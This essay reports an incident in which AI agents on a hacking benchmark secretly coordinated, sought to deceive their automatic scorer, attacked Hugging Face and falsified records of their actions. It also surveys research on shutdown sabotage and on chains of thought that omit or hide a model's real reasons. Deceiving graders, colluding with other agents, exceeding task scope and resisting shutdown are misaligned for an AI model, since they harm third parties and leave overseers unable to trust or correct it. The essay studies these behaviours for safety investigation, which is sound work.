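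In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, using one particular weakness in a program. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

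OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

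Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Before the investigation, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had described the goal as stealing answers. The agents as a group already had a way to produce the flag for any exercise, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by cheating.

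OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had. These agents didn't need the attack even to cheat, so it would be wrong to say that they attacked because attacking brought the highest reward. To understand the attack, we need to know what the agents assumed about the scorer, and we can't learn that from the reward function.

To find the motives, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every reason each one gave. These are the main ones:

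| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared access or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The average agent gave more than three reasons, so the list doesn't show which one led each agent to act. The model also picked a main motive for each agent, choosing understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. The investigators say these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want old attempts for clues about the scorer. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help and joined hoping to find something interesting.

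The transcripts also show that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, though one agent refused to take part. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried.

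The wish to do well on their own exercises doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour either. They often shared what they found with no benefit to themselves, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances. One agent with much of its budget left wrote that sacrificing its run would give the team information, and agreed to do so. Some volunteers thought they would fail anyway, so they had less to lose. Even so, a general drive to keep running would have made them reluctant to volunteer. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain why they were so ready to help, but the investigators could not pursue it.

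### How firm the motive is

The transcripts are unusually rich evidence, but some are partly false. In at least 96 of them, over 7% of the total, the agents deliberately falsified records of actions. The investigators noticed only small, obvious tests and found no sign of large-scale falsification, but they caution that more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

The investigators also had far more text than they could read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators discovered only later, and it often described events from the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had attached a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change, and its analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol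 lied to them but could not rule it out. They also had no time to check the list of motives in detail.

These problems weaken the 60% figure much more than the claim that agents were interested in the scorer. The figure depends on a model's judgement about which of several overlapping reasons came first. An error in the count would hardly affect the claim, because the messages and the agents' other projects show the same interest.

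One could get better evidence by restarting agents from the moment before they joined, telling half of them truthfully that no one would check how they had obtained the flag, and seeing how many of that half still took part. If few did, deceiving the scorer would be a reason they actually acted on, and not just one they mentioned. But the investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

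They also had no mandate to investigate how training produced the behaviour. METR had called for such investigations some weeks earlier. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Investigators would ask what motives drove the misbehaviour, whether particular training runs had reinforced it, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the planned remedy would address the cause.

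This would require much more access than the investigators had in August. They would need to run the models in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. METR also recommends removing parts of the training data and retraining, to see whether the behaviour disappears. This is the reverse of the CoinRun experiment in which researchers added a few randomly placed coins. Retraining a large language model would cost far more, and METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

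For the Hugging Face attack, the search would have to start well before July. Wijk and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If agents that shared answers there earned higher rewards, training would have reinforced the sharing. No published evidence shows whether this happened.

### Can a model's stated reasons be trusted?

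Most of what we know about the agents' motives comes from what they wrote. A model can write about its reasons before it acts, in its *chain of thought*, or afterwards, in reply to a question. Only the chain of thought can influence the action, because the model reads its earlier text as it produces each new token.

The shutdown experiments show that models' later accounts of their behaviour can be unreliable. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, the researchers asked models to repeat their instructions, describe what they had done and say whether they had complied. Many admitted the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. One claimed to have followed instructions to override the shutdown, although it had been instructed to allow it.

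Another common excuse in the models' output was that the developer's instructions took priority over the user's request to allow a shutdown. OpenAI does train its models to rank instructions this way. To test the excuse, the researchers moved the request into the developer's instructions, where it should have carried more weight, but the models sabotaged the shutdown *more* often. Schlatter and colleagues later found the same pattern consistently. Although this ranking would have justified the models' behaviour, it can't have been the cause.

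In 2025 Anthropic found a similar mismatch in a much simpler case, when it traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways in the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. That method also gives 95, but the network did not use it. The model had learned from human writing how people explain addition, and had learned separately how to add.

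The chain of thought can also omit a factor that changed the model's answer. In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers asked two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The model's answer without the hint serves as the foil and shows that the hint made the difference, but the reasoning usually gave other grounds.

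The researchers also trained a model on questions where a clue pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. It learned to follow the clue in more than 99% of cases, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned the clue in fewer than 2%. Rewarding only the final answer does not train a model to give its reasoning in full.

There is still a good case for reading what models write. A model can follow a hint or add two small numbers without writing anything down, because these tasks take very little computation. But a model that has to plan dozens of steps will usually need its written notes, because it can do only a limited amount of computation per token. If it needs the text to reach its answer, the text is part of the computation, as the plan in the Sokoban network was. The hint studies show that the chain of thought can omit an influence on a choice, but the rest of the text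 may still have contributed to that choice.

The newest evidence, from the Hugging Face investigation, supports this. The agents wrote openly about cheating, the attack being out of scope and making their actions look legitimate. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues searched for agents planning to falsify their reasoning and found none. Someone who saw just the actions could easily have concluded that the agents' motive was only to steal answers.

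What the agents wrote sometimes visibly affected their actions too. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but raised the concern with the other agents that this would be manipulative. Another agent objected for the same reason, and the first noted the refusal and did not send the email.

This openness may depend on how developers train their models. The investigators weren't sure why the agents assumed that the scorer would ignore their reasoning, but they point out that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers showed that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to go on cheating without writing about it. So if developers use the chain of thought to punish misbehaviour as well as to find it, the chain of thought may stop being useful for either purpose.

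A chain of thought is also easier to work with than activity inside a network, because anyone can read it and change it. In 2023 Anthropic researchers cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then let the models continue. The answers changed often on some kinds of question and rarely on others. An investigator could delete the sentence in which an agent concludes that its task is impossible, or replace it with the opposite, and see whether the agent still joins an attack. If it does, the investigator should look for the motive elsewhere.
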